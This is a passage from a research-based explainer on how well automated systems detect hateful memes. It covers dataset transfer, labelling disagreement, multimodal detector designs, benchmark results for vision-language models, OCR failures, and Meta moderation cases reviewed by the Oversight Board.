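Kirk and colleagues tested whether models trained on Hateful Memes, a Facebook dataset, could handle ordinary memes from Pinterest. More than a fifth of the Pinterest memes were plain text or screenshots, which Hateful Memes lacks. Faces were also more common in Hateful Memes, appearing in about 72% of its memes, compared with 52% of the Pinterest memes labelled hateful and 39% of the rest.

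They tested several models on 540 memes from Facebook's development set, first with the supplied captions and then with captions read by OCR. They then tested the same models on a Pinterest sample of the same size, also with OCR captions. The scores are F1.

| Model | Facebook memes, supplied text | Facebook memes, OCR text | Pinterest memes, OCR text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion (words and picture) | 0.499 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
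| Concat BERT (words and picture) | 0.321 | 0.278 | 0.184 |
| MMBT-Grid (words and picture) | 0.396 | 0.328 | 0.351 |
| Text BERT (words only) | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.327 |
| Image-Grid (picture only) | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.351 |
| Linear model on CLIP features (picture only) | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.569 |

Late fusion averages the scores of a text classifier and a picture classifier. Its first drop, from 0.499 to 0.471, is due to OCR errors alone, because the memes and labels are the same. The larger drop, to 0.377 on Pinterest, has several possible causes because both the memes and the labels are new. Four of the other five models did slightly or clearly better on Pinterest than on Facebook's memes with OCR text.

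The last model in the table, a simple linear classifier that Kirk and colleagues fitted to CLIP's image features, had the steadiest performance. OpenAI trained CLIP on about 400 million images and their captions from the internet, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that this broad training explains why the model could handle unfamiliar memes. The model also doesn't use OCR text, so OCR errors can't affect it.

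In both samples 37% of the memes were hateful, so a filter that flagged everything would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.37 and an F1 of 0.54. The CLIP model's F1 is only just above that, and the other five models score below it.

The Pinterest labels are weak as well. Kirk and colleagues labelled a meme hateful if it turned up in a search for slurs or phrases such as "sexist memes", and not hateful if it turned up in a search for words such as "wholesome", "food" or "maths". Nobody checked the memes individually. A model could do fairly well on these labels by telling pictures of food from pictures of people. The researchers acknowledged that keyword labels may miss subtler hate and may not match Facebook's policy, and they planned to have people label the set. Their clearest result is the OCR comparison on Facebook's own memes, which doesn't use the Pinterest labels.

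### From Facebook to 4chan

A second transfer test, in *Feels Bad Man* by Jennifer, Tahmasbi and colleagues (2022), used memes from the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. The researchers avoided the OCR problem by correcting the OCR output by hand. They trained UNITER, a model that processes words and pictures together, on Facebook's memes and tested it on 750 hateful and 1,001 harmless memes from 4chan.

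It did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56. Its recall was 0.24, so it missed about 570 of the 750 hateful memes. When Jennifer and colleagues trained UNITER on 4chan memes instead, it reached an AUROC of 0.99 on other 4chan memes, with a recall of 0.93. The earlier failure was therefore due to the training examples rather than the model's design.

The 0.99 probably overstates the model's performance, since the test used only 400 memes and viral memes exist in many similar versions, some of which may have been in both the training and the test data. The Facebook-trained model's failure is less likely to be an artifact of the test. Facebook's memes had almost no slurs and only stock photographs, so training on them prepared the model poorly for 4chan. The definitions of hate also differed slightly, but not enough to explain such low recall.

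### Does the surrounding post help?

Most of these datasets present memes alone, although memes on platforms usually appear with a post. One post in M3 reads only "Can't come soon enough", and the dataset labels the post and meme together as encouraging suicide. Reviewers who saw only the post or only the meme could easily judge it differently.

Xing and colleagues gathered 3.8 million pictures with their posts from X, Weibo (a Chinese platform) and 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board between January and March 2024. Filtering by length and readability left about 535,000. Three vision-language models then labelled memes as hateful or normal and sorted the hateful ones into categories. The software accepted labels on which the models largely agreed and sent the rest to people. The team dropped memes that stayed ambiguous, which left 3,179. Three graduates voted to keep 2,455 of these, more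 than half of which came from 4chan.

The researchers then tested eight models without training them on the task (zero-shot), first with the meme alone and then with the post added. The table gives accuracy and recall in percent.

| Model | Accuracy, meme only | Accuracy, with post | Recall, meme only | Recall, with post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 53.7 | 53.7 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 66.5 | 59.5 | 98.0 | 44.8 |
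| GLM-4.1V 9B | 76.7 | 77.1 | 57.7 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 76.2 | 74.8 | 76.5 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90.3 | 86.5 | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 86.8 | 86.0 | 82.9 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4o | 86.3 | 85.5 | 80.1 | 89.5 |
| Gemini-3 | 67.0 | 73.4 | 41.7 | 59.9 |

When the tested models were given the post as well as the meme, accuracy fell for five, rose for two and stayed the same for one. The unchanged result doesn't show whether the post helped, because the smaller LLaVA model flagged every meme both times. Xing and colleagues conclude that current models struggle to use the post. This is surprising because the models that labelled the memes as hateful or not were also given the post, so adding it should have brought the tested models closer to the labels.

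The drop in accuracy varies a lot between models. For GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL, it is less than one percentage point, or about 20 of 2,455 memes, which is too few to support a strong conclusion. The kind of mistake changed more. With the post, GPT-4o caught more hateful memes but its precision fell from 94% to 84%, and Gemini-3, GLM-4.1V and Qwen3-VL shifted in the same direction. An operator that cares most about missed hate might accept that trade-off, so the post could still be useful despite the lower accuracy.

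Adding the post also made six of the eight models worse at naming the category of hate. The labels may be part of the reason. The labelling models were instructed to choose categories from the content of the image, and their instructions did not include the post, so a tested model that took the post into account could have chosen a different category from the official one.

One of the labelling models, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, was also among the eight that Xing and colleagues tested. It had the highest accuracy in both settings, but those scores partly measure agreement with its own earlier answers. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may use the post better.

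### Whose labels?

All of these scores are calculated as if the labels were correct, but people often disagree about them. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In a trial run for HarMeme, kappa was between 0.26 and 0.34 for labels of how harmful a meme was. After the labelers were trained, it rose to between 0.67 and 0.75. Kappa was 0.67 for Hateful Memes. For AHA-Memes, it was 0.91 on the basic question of whether a meme is hateful.

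High agreement partly results from how researchers prepare the data. They train annotators to read the guidelines in the same way, which makes labels consistent but doesn't mean that users or moderators elsewhere would agree. Kiela and colleagues also discarded memes on which even their experts disagreed, and M3 excludes ambiguous memes in the same way, but a platform can't discard its hard cases.

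Labels vary with annotators' expertise and nationality. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) relabelled 2,030 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset, separating a rude tone from intolerant content, such as attacks on a group's identity. Two experts agreed on intolerance for 90% of the memes, but a trained non-expert agreed with them on only 67% to 69%. According to Kmainasi and colleagues, Bui and colleagues found in 2025 that annotators from five countries agreed on meme labels 74% of the time, while Americans and Indians agreed only 67% of the time.

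The relabelling by Herrmann and colleagues also separated rudeness from intolerance, which a single "hateful" label does not do. They found that 13% of the memes were rude without being intolerant, while 6% were intolerant but politely worded. The original label captured most attacks on identity but largely missed political intolerance. A company whose policy covers political intolerance could therefore choose a detector with an excellent score on Hateful Memes and find that it misses much of what the policy forbids.

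Changing how a task is defined can change a large share of a dataset's labels. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2025) describes relabelling memes from five existing datasets under one scheme. The share of labels that changed ranged from 2.26% to 36.54%, mainly because the datasets had defined their tasks differently. On the dataset with the most changes, a detector that matched every old label would agree with only about 63% of the new ones.

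Dataset scores are still useful for comparing detectors on the same memes, but small differences mean little. The original Hateful Memes test set has about 1,000 memes, so a lead of two percentage points amounts to about 20 memes, some of which other annotators would have labelled differently. No dataset score gives a detector's recall on the traffic of a particular platform or AI company. To estimate that, the company needs a random sample of its users' uploads, including screenshots and unreadable pictures, labelled according to its own policy.

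## How do detection models combine words and pictures, and how accurate are they?

Dataset scores can be used to compare ways of building a filter, though they don't measure its recall on a real platform. Researchers have tried four main designs for judging a meme's words and picture together, and the skunk meme illustrates how they differ.

### Adding up two scores

The simplest design is late fusion, which adds or averages the scores of a text classifier and a picture classifier. The skunk caption and the skunk photograph are each harmless on their own, so both get low scores and the filter lets the meme through.

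Training can raise both scores until their total passes the threshold, but the caption and the photograph keep those scores in every other meme. Suppose a second insulting meme puts "your singing is lovely" on a photograph of a crow, and the filter flags any total above 1. The filter catches both insults only if each total is above 1, which means the four scores add up to more than 2. Swapping the pictures puts the compliment about smell on the crow and the compliment about singing on the skunk. These memes make little sense and are harmless, but they use the same four scores. Their totals therefore also add up to more than 2, so at least one of them is above 1. However developers train it, the filter must either miss an insult or flag a harmless meme.

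Some researchers use the name "late fusion" for a more capable design. Kmainasi and colleagues' late-fusion models for Arabic memes join the internal features of a text model and a picture model, then pass them to a small neural network that can learn which combinations matter. The best of these had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 for hateful memes and the F1 for harmless ones) of 0.730, compared with 0.709 for the best text-only model and 0.657 for the best picture-only model.

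### Mixing words with parts of the picture

Joint transformers, such as VisualBERT, combine words and pictures much earlier. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* that early meme detectors of this kind relied on Faster R-CNN, the object detector that Rosetta adapted to find words. For the skunk meme, the detector might pick out the animal and the grass as separate regions. The model turns each region and each word of the caption into a list of numbers, then puts all the lists into one sequence.

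Each layer of the transformer compares every item in the sequence with the others and updates it with information from them, giving more weight to those that seem relevant. The numbers representing "smell" might be influenced a lot by the skunk region and little by "today". With a photograph of roses, the same word would end up with different numbers. A classifier at the end can therefore treat the two memes differently, if the object detector found the skunk and the model learned from its training examples what the combination means.

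### Multiplying CLIP features

Later detectors often build on CLIP, a model that turns a picture and a text into two lists of features. It was trained on captioned images to make the two lists similar when the picture and text match. A simple linear classifier applied to both lists side by side would bring back the problem with the crow, because it only adds up the features' separate contributions. Hate-CLIPper (Kumar and Nandakumar, 2022) instead multiplies every text feature by every picture feature and gives the resulting matrix to a classifier.

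Suppose there are only two text features, "compliment" and "fact about animals", and two picture features, "bad smell" and "flowers". Each is 0.9 where it fits and 0.1 where it doesn't. The four products for each meme are then:

| Meme | Compliment × bad smell | Compliment × flowers | Fact × bad smell | Fact × flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Love the way you smell today" on a skunk | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
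| The same caption on roses | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| "Skunks have a very particular smell" on a skunk | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

Only the insult has a high value in the first column, so even a simple classifier can learn to flag it. Real CLIP features don't have such clear names. A thousand text features and a thousand picture features would also make a million products. A lighter version of Hate-CLIPper keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, multiplying each text feature by the picture feature in the same position.

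### Asking a vision-language model

Prompting a vision-language model with the meme and a definition of hate speech takes no training, but the model may rarely flag anything. When Kmainasi and colleagues prompted Qwen3-VL 8B, a fairly small open model, it caught only 32% of the hateful memes. They then fine-tuned it, adjusting it on labelled memes to make the right answer more probable. The fine-tuned model caught 66%, and macro-F1 rose from 0.643 to 0.768, the best result on their dataset.

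Retrieving labeled examples is a less resource-intensive way to show a model what counts as hateful. For each new meme, Kmainasi and colleagues searched the training set for memes with similar words and pictures and put five of them, with their labels, into the prompt. This raised recall to 45%. With only one example, the overall score was lower than with none.

Mei and colleagues use retrieved examples for a vote instead. They first fine-tune a vision-language model on labelled memes, then freeze it and train a small network that turns the model's internal state for each meme into a list of numbers. For every training meme, their software finds a similar meme with the same label and a similar one with the opposite label. Training pulls the first closer and pushes the second away by reducing this loss, where *a* is the similarity to the meme with the same label and *b* the similarity to the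 other:

loss = −log( eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) )

For the skunk meme, the similar meme with the opposite label might be the same photograph with the factual caption. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.9, the loss is 0.85. If training raises *a* to 0.9 and lowers *b* to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.37. To judge a new meme, the system finds its nearest labelled neighbours, adds up the similarities of the hateful ones and subtracts those of the harmless ones. Two hateful neighbours at 0.8 and 0.6 and a harmless one at 0.7 give a score of 0.7, so the system labels the meme hateful. The store of labelled memes works a little like a matching bank, but it finds related memes as well as copies. An operator can add to it without retraining the model.

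In *MemeLogos*, Gu, Hou and colleagues (2026) retrieve general rules instead of memes. They started from MemeMind, a dataset of memes with written explanations of why each is or isn't harmful. Software grouped memes that work in similar ways, and a language model condensed the groups into 2,541 rules. The detector first interprets a new meme without help. It then receives up to three rules about harmful memes and three about harmless ones, and checks which apply. For the skunk meme, one rule might describe mocking a person through an animal, and another might describe plain facts about animals.

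With these rules, Qwen3-VL 8B's accuracy on MemeMind rose from 73.2% to 87.0%, and extra training raised it to 89.5%. When Gu and colleagues supplied rules but replaced the checking step with ordinary prompting, accuracy fell to 64.6%, lower than with no rules.

### From 64.7% to 82.1% on Hateful Memes

The best 2020 baseline on Hateful Memes was 64.7% accurate. Mei and colleagues compared several later designs on the same dataset. In the table, Qwen2-VL 7B is an open vision-language model from 2024, and RGCL is an earlier CLIP-based detector that also learns from retrieved examples.

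| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 72.0% | 0.798 |
| Hate-CLIPper | 76.1% | 0.855 |
| RGCL | 78.8% | 0.870 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, zero-shot | 63.2% | 0.719 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, four examples in the prompt | 63.8% | 0.715 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 78.6% | 0.863 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, Mei and colleagues' method | 82.1% | 0.911 |

The last result is close to the 84.7% that trained people reached. Prompting Qwen2-VL without fine-tuning did no better than the 2020 baseline, and ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy only to that of RGCL, which uses the much smaller CLIP model. Most of the further gain came from the first stage of Mei and colleagues' training. Accuracy was 81.4% without the second stage, which rearranges the neighbours.

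Newer general models do better than older ones without task-specific training. *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) reports a zero-shot accuracy of 74.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on Hateful Memes. That is well above the older open model and slightly above fine-tuned CLIP, but below the other trained detectors in the table.

### A small trained model against four large ones

In *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, Sharma and Patil (2026) compared leading general models with MemePIVOT, a detector they built on CLIP. One half of MemePIVOT uses CLIP's features for the whole caption and the whole picture. The other half matches individual words with small patches of the picture, and can leave words and patches unmatched if nothing fits. In the skunk meme, "smell" might match the patches showing the animal, while "today" stays unmatched. A final network combines the two halves, accounting for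 how much evidence each provides and whether they disagree.

MemePIVOT averaged 88.0% accuracy on HarMeme's 354 test memes about COVID-19, while Hate-CLIPper reached 85.7% in the same comparison. The half of MemePIVOT that analyzes the whole meme scored 84.6% by itself, so the remaining parts added about 12 correct answers.

Sharma and Patil then gave the same memes to four models they picked from a leaderboard in April 2026. Each model received the picture, the caption and a one-sentence definition of harm, and had to answer with only a 0 or a 1.

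| Model | Accuracy | Harmful memes caught | Harmless memes flagged | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 92 of 124 | 43 of 230 | 95,842 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.5% | 39 of 124 | 23 of 230 | 110,193 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4% | 31 of 124 | 19 of 230 | 489,911 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | About 1 in 5 | About 1 in 6 | 378,451 |

Sharma and Patil report accuracy and AUROC, and the two middle columns are calculated from those scores. When a model answers only 0 or 1, its AUROC is the average of its recall and the share of harmless memes it lets through. HarMeme's test set has 124 harmful and 230 harmless memes, so the two scores determine how many of each a model classified correctly. Kimi's scores don't correspond to whole numbers of memes, perhaps because it failed to answer some.

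A filter that flagged nothing would classify 65.0% of the memes in this test correctly. GPT-5.5 and Gemini got only 16 and 12 more memes right than that, and Kimi got fewer. The AUROC figures, 0.607 for GPT-5.5 and 0.929 for MemePIVOT, make the gap between those two models look larger than it is, because MemePIVOT's graded scores can rank memes more finely than GPT-5.5's answers of 0 or 1.

Providers usually charge by the token, which is a word fragment or an equivalent piece of a picture. Claude used about 270 tokens per meme and Gemini almost 1,400. Sharma and Patil conclude that such models are too expensive for moderation across the internet, but they give no prices and no running cost for MemePIVOT.

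MemePIVOT leads the general models because it was trained on HarMeme's own labelled memes, not because of its design. Mei and colleagues had already reached 88.2% on HarMeme in 2025 by training LLaVA-1.5 7B, a small vision-language model that scored only 48.6% when they prompted it without training. Newer general models than those in the test may do better.

### Misunderstanding or a different definition?

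From that training, the detectors could have learned to understand memes or to predict which ones HarMeme's annotators would label harmful.

There is good evidence that smaller models misunderstand memes. Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) built a test called MuPHI in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*. Every harmful item in it combines a picture and a caption that are each harmless on their own. The harmless items use the same pictures with different captions, and judging them takes no knowledge of politics or old television shows. Six open models had zero-shot macro-F1 scores between 45.9% and 67.3%, while guessing gets about 50%.

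Their explanations suggest that the models often failed to connect the words with the picture. In one item, the words "look like a million bucks" appear on a picture of a machine with $100 bills coming out of it. A model described the machine and explained the idiom correctly, but labeled the item harmless because it missed that the two together made a joke about counterfeiting. The open models nearly always described the words and picture well, but depending on the model and prompt, they identified why the combination was harmful in only 52% to 76% of the explanations that Saha and colleagues checked. Asking them to describe each part before combining the two raised macro-F1 by 17.5 points on average.

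GPT-5.5 did much better, with a zero-shot macro-F1 of 81.1% on MuPHI. It scored 71.7% on Hateful Memes and, based on the counts in the table above, about 61% on HarMeme. The prompts differed, and the two older datasets require more outside knowledge. Even so, GPT-5.5 can usually tell when a harmless caption and a harmless picture are harmful together, so poor understanding alone probably does not explain why it missed 85 of HarMeme's 124 harmful memes.

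GPT-5.5's errors on MemeMind suggest that it uses a stricter definition of harm than the annotators did. Gu and colleagues found that 87.0% of the memes it flagged were labeled harmful, but it caught only 57.4% of the harmful ones. On HarMeme, 23 of the 62 memes it flagged were not labeled harmful. Nearly all of them should have been if its definition were only stricter, so it seems to differ from the annotators' in other ways too. HarMeme's annotators counted damage to politicians and companies as harm, and a single sentence in a prompt leaves a lot of room for interpretation. With the same sentence, Claude caught more than twice as many harmful memes as GPT-5.5.

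Mei and colleagues' vote among neighbours is a more direct test because it supplies new labels without changing the model. They trained Qwen2-VL 7B on Hateful Memes and tested it on HarMeme, where its classifier was right 52.2% of the time. A vote among labelled HarMeme memes, using the same trained model, was right 81.7% of the time. The model already separated many of the harmful memes from the harmless ones, but labelled examples were needed to identify which were harmful. Those examples also added COVID-19 memes, so the definition can't account for the whole gain.

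Sometimes the two explanations are hard to separate. Kmainasi and colleagues examined hateful Arabic memes that Gemini 2.5 Pro had missed. The model read the dialect correctly and recognised the pictures, but it treated implicit attacks on women or religious groups as humour or satire. This could reflect a failure to interpret the attacks or a more permissive standard for jokes.

Misunderstanding explains many of the smaller models' errors, while a difference in definitions probably explains more of the gap for GPT-5.5 and Gemini on HarMeme. Sharma and Patil did not give the general models the annotators' full guidelines, which would have been a better test.

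### Training on one subject, testing on another

A trained detector can lose its advantage on a new dataset. Sharma and Patil trained MemePIVOT and three other detectors on PrideMM's memes about Pride, then tested them on Hateful Memes. MemePIVOT scored 61.1% and the others between 54.6% and 58.0%, where guessing gets about 50%. GPT-5-mini scored 74.2% without any training for the task. An operator whose users post about many subjects might therefore do better with a general model than with a detector trained on memes unlike theirs.

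Differences in definition can't explain all of this. HarMeme's COVID-19 memes have a companion set about US politics, labelled under the same scheme. Saha and colleagues trained three detectors on the COVID-19 memes and tested them on both sets. The scores are macro-F1 in percent.

| Detector | COVID-19 memes | Political memes |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Cap, which adds written descriptions of the picture | 80.8 | 49.8 |
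| RGCL | 76.2 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, fine-tuned | 76.9 | 48.9 |

The detectors had apparently learned which words and images tend to be harmful in memes about the pandemic, and much of that did not help with memes about elections. Saha and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence on topic by rewarding a model for sound explanations as well as correct answers. When they trained on any of three datasets, scores on the other datasets rose by 2.5 points on average. Training on Hateful Memes lowered most of the scores on other datasets, possibly because its labels are inconsistent.

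Gu and colleagues' rules transferred better. Rules drawn from MemeMind raised Qwen3-VL 8B's accuracy on PrideMM from 64.7% to 77.5% without any training on PrideMM. Mei and colleagues' best model, which was trained on PrideMM, reached 78.1%.

### Which memes go wrong?

Bhaskar and colleagues built FBHM, a set of memes, to show which kinds of meme a detector gets wrong, since an overall score doesn't. They designed 500 base memes around 25 patterns, such as sarcasm, visual metaphor and criticism of hate speech. They made ten versions of each, changing only the group it mentions, such as Muslims, women, men or immigrants. They kept 4,500 of the 5,000 memes for testing, and two-thirds of those are hateful.

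| Model | Macro-F1, Hateful Memes | Macro-F1, FBHM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B, zero-shot | 68.3 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, fine-tuned on Hateful Memes | 74.1 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, zero-shot | 70.0 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, zero-shot | 73.6 | 50.2 |

Flagging every meme in FBHM would give a macro-F1 of 40. Fine-tuning on Hateful Memes improved results on that dataset but not on FBHM.

The hateful memes that models missed often sounded positive. Some expressed mock compassion, and others stated a tolerant view and then reversed it by announcing "opposite day". Models also missed memes that refer to a group in code. Among harmless memes, unusual lettering caused the most false alarms. Bhaskar and colleagues think the models failed to read the friendly part of the caption but still recognised the name of the group. Models also flagged memes that criticise hatred, since these mention both hatred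 and the group it targets. On a platform, such errors silence people who are defending the group the rule is meant to protect.

Some of the missed memes are arguably not hateful. GPT-4.1-mini missed a cluster of 32 whose typical caption is a joke about men who go shopping and come home with another gaming mouse. The definition in the prompt requires violent or dehumanizing speech, a claim of inferiority, a call for exclusion or mockery of a hate crime. Unless the picture adds something, many people would also label these memes not hateful. Each base meme appears in up to ten versions, so one debatable label can count as ten errors.

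Bhaskar and colleagues raised Qwen3-VL's score on FBHM from 46.0 to 72.8 with 500 labelled memes, made from 50 base memes. They left the model's weights unchanged and added a learned list of numbers to its internal state at each layer. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 500 memes scored 46.6, and putting 32 examples in the prompt scored 48.7. Such a large gain from so little data suggests that the model already had much of the information it needed. The model may also have learned the patterns used by the dataset's builders and how they labelled them, because the test memes follow the same 25 patterns. The method needs access to a model's internal state, so customers who can only send requests to a closed model can't use it.

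### When OCR loses the caption

Most of these detectors receive an accurate transcript of the caption, which a real filter may not have. In *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning*, Breiteneder, Masoudian and colleagues (2026) ran three free OCR programs on HarMeme's COVID-19 and political memes. They measured the word error rate, the number of words the software got wrong, missed or added as a share of the words in the correct text. It was 52% for PaddleOCR, 55% for EasyOCR and 81% for Tesseract.

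They then removed the captions from some of the COVID-19 test memes, leaving only the picture. The table shows F1 in percent as the share of memes with captions falls. MOMENTA is a harmful-meme detector, and the last two rows show versions of Breiteneder and colleagues' detector, which uses CLIP features.

| Detector | All captions | 70% | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | 77.6 | 71.2 | 67.5 | 55.0 |
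| MOMENTA | 80.8 | 70.4 | 63.5 | 43.0 |
| Features joined before scoring | 80.8 | 66.8 | 56.3 | 17.3 |
| Words and picture scored separately | 78.7 | 71.7 | 68.1 | 61.0 |

The last row is a form of late fusion, the design that can't handle both the skunk and the crow. It holds up best when captions are missing because the detector can still use the picture's score. The joined version was trained on complete memes and does poorly when half of its input is missing. With every caption present, late fusion scored only 2.1 points lower, which suggests that few of these memes depend on the combination of words and picture as the skunk meme does.

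Whether a garbled caption is better than none depends on the detector. On a harder task with three levels of harm, MOMENTA's F1 fell from 52.1 with correct captions to 40.8 with PaddleOCR's output and 16.6 with no captions. The F1 of the detector that scores words and picture separately fell from 54.2 with correct captions to 50.0 with PaddleOCR's output, slightly below the 51.1 it reached with no captions.

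A vision-language model can read the caption from the picture itself, so it may still have the words when a separate OCR program fails. Its published scores may still overstate its accuracy in real use, because Sharma and Patil, like Bhaskar and colleagues, supplied the text along with the image. Breiteneder and colleagues also departed from real conditions by removing captions at random, since real OCR tends to fail on small, stylised or distorted lettering.

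## How often do platforms' systems get these posts wrong?

Instagram removed a breast cancer awareness post in October 2020 after its automated systems missed the words on the picture. The post, by a user in Brazil, combined eight photographs of symptoms with a title and short descriptions in Portuguese. Five of the photographs showed uncovered nipples, which Facebook, Instagram's owner, generally banned but allowed for breast cancer awareness. Facebook's nudity classifier detected the nipples, but its systems failed to recognise the words "breast cancer", and the software removed the post without human review.

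The user appealed, but Facebook learned of the mistake only when the Oversight Board took the case. Facebook created the Board to review its moderation decisions, and the Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company. According to the Board's *Case Decision 2020-004-IG-UA*, Facebook restored the post in December, after the October awareness campaign had ended.

Here the filter missed the words that made the picture acceptable, so it treated the picture as harmful. Usually, missing the words in a picture lets something harmful through.

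Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* describes the fix, which Meta deployed in July 2021. Instagram's software got better at finding text about breast cancer and sent posts containing it to human reviewers instead of removing them. Between February 25 and March 27, 2023, reviewers received 2,500 posts that the older software would have removed. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) cites a figure from Meta of 1,000 posts between March 21 and April 18. Neither number is an error rate, because some of those posts may have been real violations and the software may still have removed other awareness posts.

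Meta did remove some awareness posts from October and November 2024. Fifteen users from 11 countries appealed to the Board, and Meta restored all 15 posts once the Board asked. Difficulty reading pictures was probably not the main cause of these removals. Nine of the posts showed scars, nipple tattoos or patients' own photographs and came with typed captions or hashtags, which software can search directly. The other six had drawings of symptoms.

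### A curtain in the colours of a flag

In the second case, a Facebook user in Poland posted a picture in April 2023 of a curtain with blue, pink and white stripes, like those of the transgender flag. The Polish text on the picture read "New technology. Curtains that hang themselves", and above that, "spring cleaning". As with the skunk meme, the meaning depends on the text and picture together. The words alone could be a joke about curtains, and the picture alone could show support for transgender people, but the combination encourages transgender people to kill themselves.

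Eleven users reported the post 12 times. Meta's ranking software closed 10 of these reports without human review, partly because the post scored low on severity and on how widely it was spreading. The other two went to reviewers, who each decided the post broke no rule. Three users then appealed. One appeal went to a human reviewer, who agreed with the earlier decisions, and Meta closed the other two as duplicates.

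In *Post in Polish targeting trans people*, Meta's ranking software failed first, and then its human reviewers misjudged the post. The Oversight Board thought the software could have used the poster's profile, which read "I am a transphobe". It found the reviewers' judgement more troubling, because Meta said they had applied its internal guidelines strictly. Those guidelines did not make clear that a flag can represent a group of people when no person appears in the picture, so more human review under them would probably have produced more wrong decisions.

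### Six reports about a cartoon

A third case involved a meme of Squidward, a character from the children's series *SpongeBob SquarePants*, presenting "Fun Facts About The Holocaust". The "facts" were false claims that the genocide could not have happened as historians describe it. An Instagram user posted the meme in September 2020, and users reported it six times. Software handled four of the reports, either classifying the meme as acceptable or closing the report under rules Meta had introduced to reduce reviewers' work during the pandemic. Human reviewers handled the other two reports and cleared the meme both times.

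Meta did not explicitly ban Holocaust denial until October 12, 2020, and four of the six reports came before that date. Meta told the Board that it would not have removed the meme under the old rule, so counting all six reports as failures would overstate the problem. Of the two reports made after the change, software handled one and a reviewer wrongly rejected the other in May 2023. The person who made the last report appealed, and software closed the appeal under the pandemic rules, which were still in force more than three years after the pandemic began.

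This meme's text was in plain English and broke the rule even without the picture. The reviewer got it wrong, and nothing else in Meta's system found the meme in the years after the rule changed. The poster later told the Board that the meme was a parody of far-right beliefs, but at the time they had insisted in the comments that the claims were "real history".

The Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024) also found that Meta had no good way to calculate how accurately it enforced its rule against Holocaust denial, because its reviewers labelled such posts only as "hate speech".

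### One wrong entry and 215 appeals

A single wrong decision can lead to more wrong removals, as the case of the Colombian cartoon shows. The cartoon imitates the crest of Colombia's national police, with three officers beating a person on the ground and a motto that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". A reviewer wrongly judged that it broke Meta's rules, and the company put it in a matching bank. In January 2022, the software removed a copy that a user had posted 16 months earlier.

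According to the Oversight Board, 215 users appealed the cartoon's removal, and 98% of them won. Each successful appeal restored one copy, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took the case. The successful appeals were evidence that the entry was wrong, but Meta had no reliable way to use it. The user whose case reached the Board had lost an appeal because the second reviewer found that the cartoon broke a different rule from the one Meta had first cited.

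Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that some of the company's teams used and others were expected to adopt. It suspends a bank entry so that someone can check it again, once a small number of appeals against the entry have succeeded and these make up a reasonable share of the total. Most banks also had alerts for sudden rises in appeals. Meta refused to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that figures for one part of the system could mislead because a later step may correct an earlier error. That is a fair point about any single part, but in this case the later steps didn't correct the bank's error.

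### How much can selected cases show?

The Board picks a tiny number of cases, and in all four of these, Meta admitted its mistake after the Board chose the case. These cases are good evidence that this kind of failure happens and that Meta's own checks can miss it, but they don't provide an error rate. Even the 98% figure applies to only one cartoon, whose removal was a mistake from the start.

Larger collections of appeals have a milder form of the same problem. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that hears disputes under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when its staff reviewed the content in nearly 3,000 disputes and disagreed with the platform in 59%. They disagreed with 70% of decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech (1,006 of 1,433) and 45% of decisions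 to remove posts as hate speech, though there were only 77 of these.

These shares are much higher than the platforms' general error rates because people rarely go to an outside body over a decision they consider obviously right. The share is lower for appeals within the platforms, which take less effort. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. It is lower still in a random sample of everything Meta removes, where about a tenth of removals are mistakes. These figures cover different platforms and periods, but they are consistent with people mostly appealing when they have a good case.

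### Meta's own error figures

Meta first published its global precision in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), reporting over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta made more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in three months, or between six and seven per second in total.

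In the latest figures, released with Meta's *Integrity Reports, H2 2026* (2026), Instagram had reached about 92% by the end of June 2026. Some of the improvement over 2025 may come from Meta acting on fewer posts. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* describes Meta's January 2025 announcement that its software would look only for severe violations and leave the rest until a user reported them. A filter that leaves doubtful posts alone removes fewer posts wrongly but also misses more violations.

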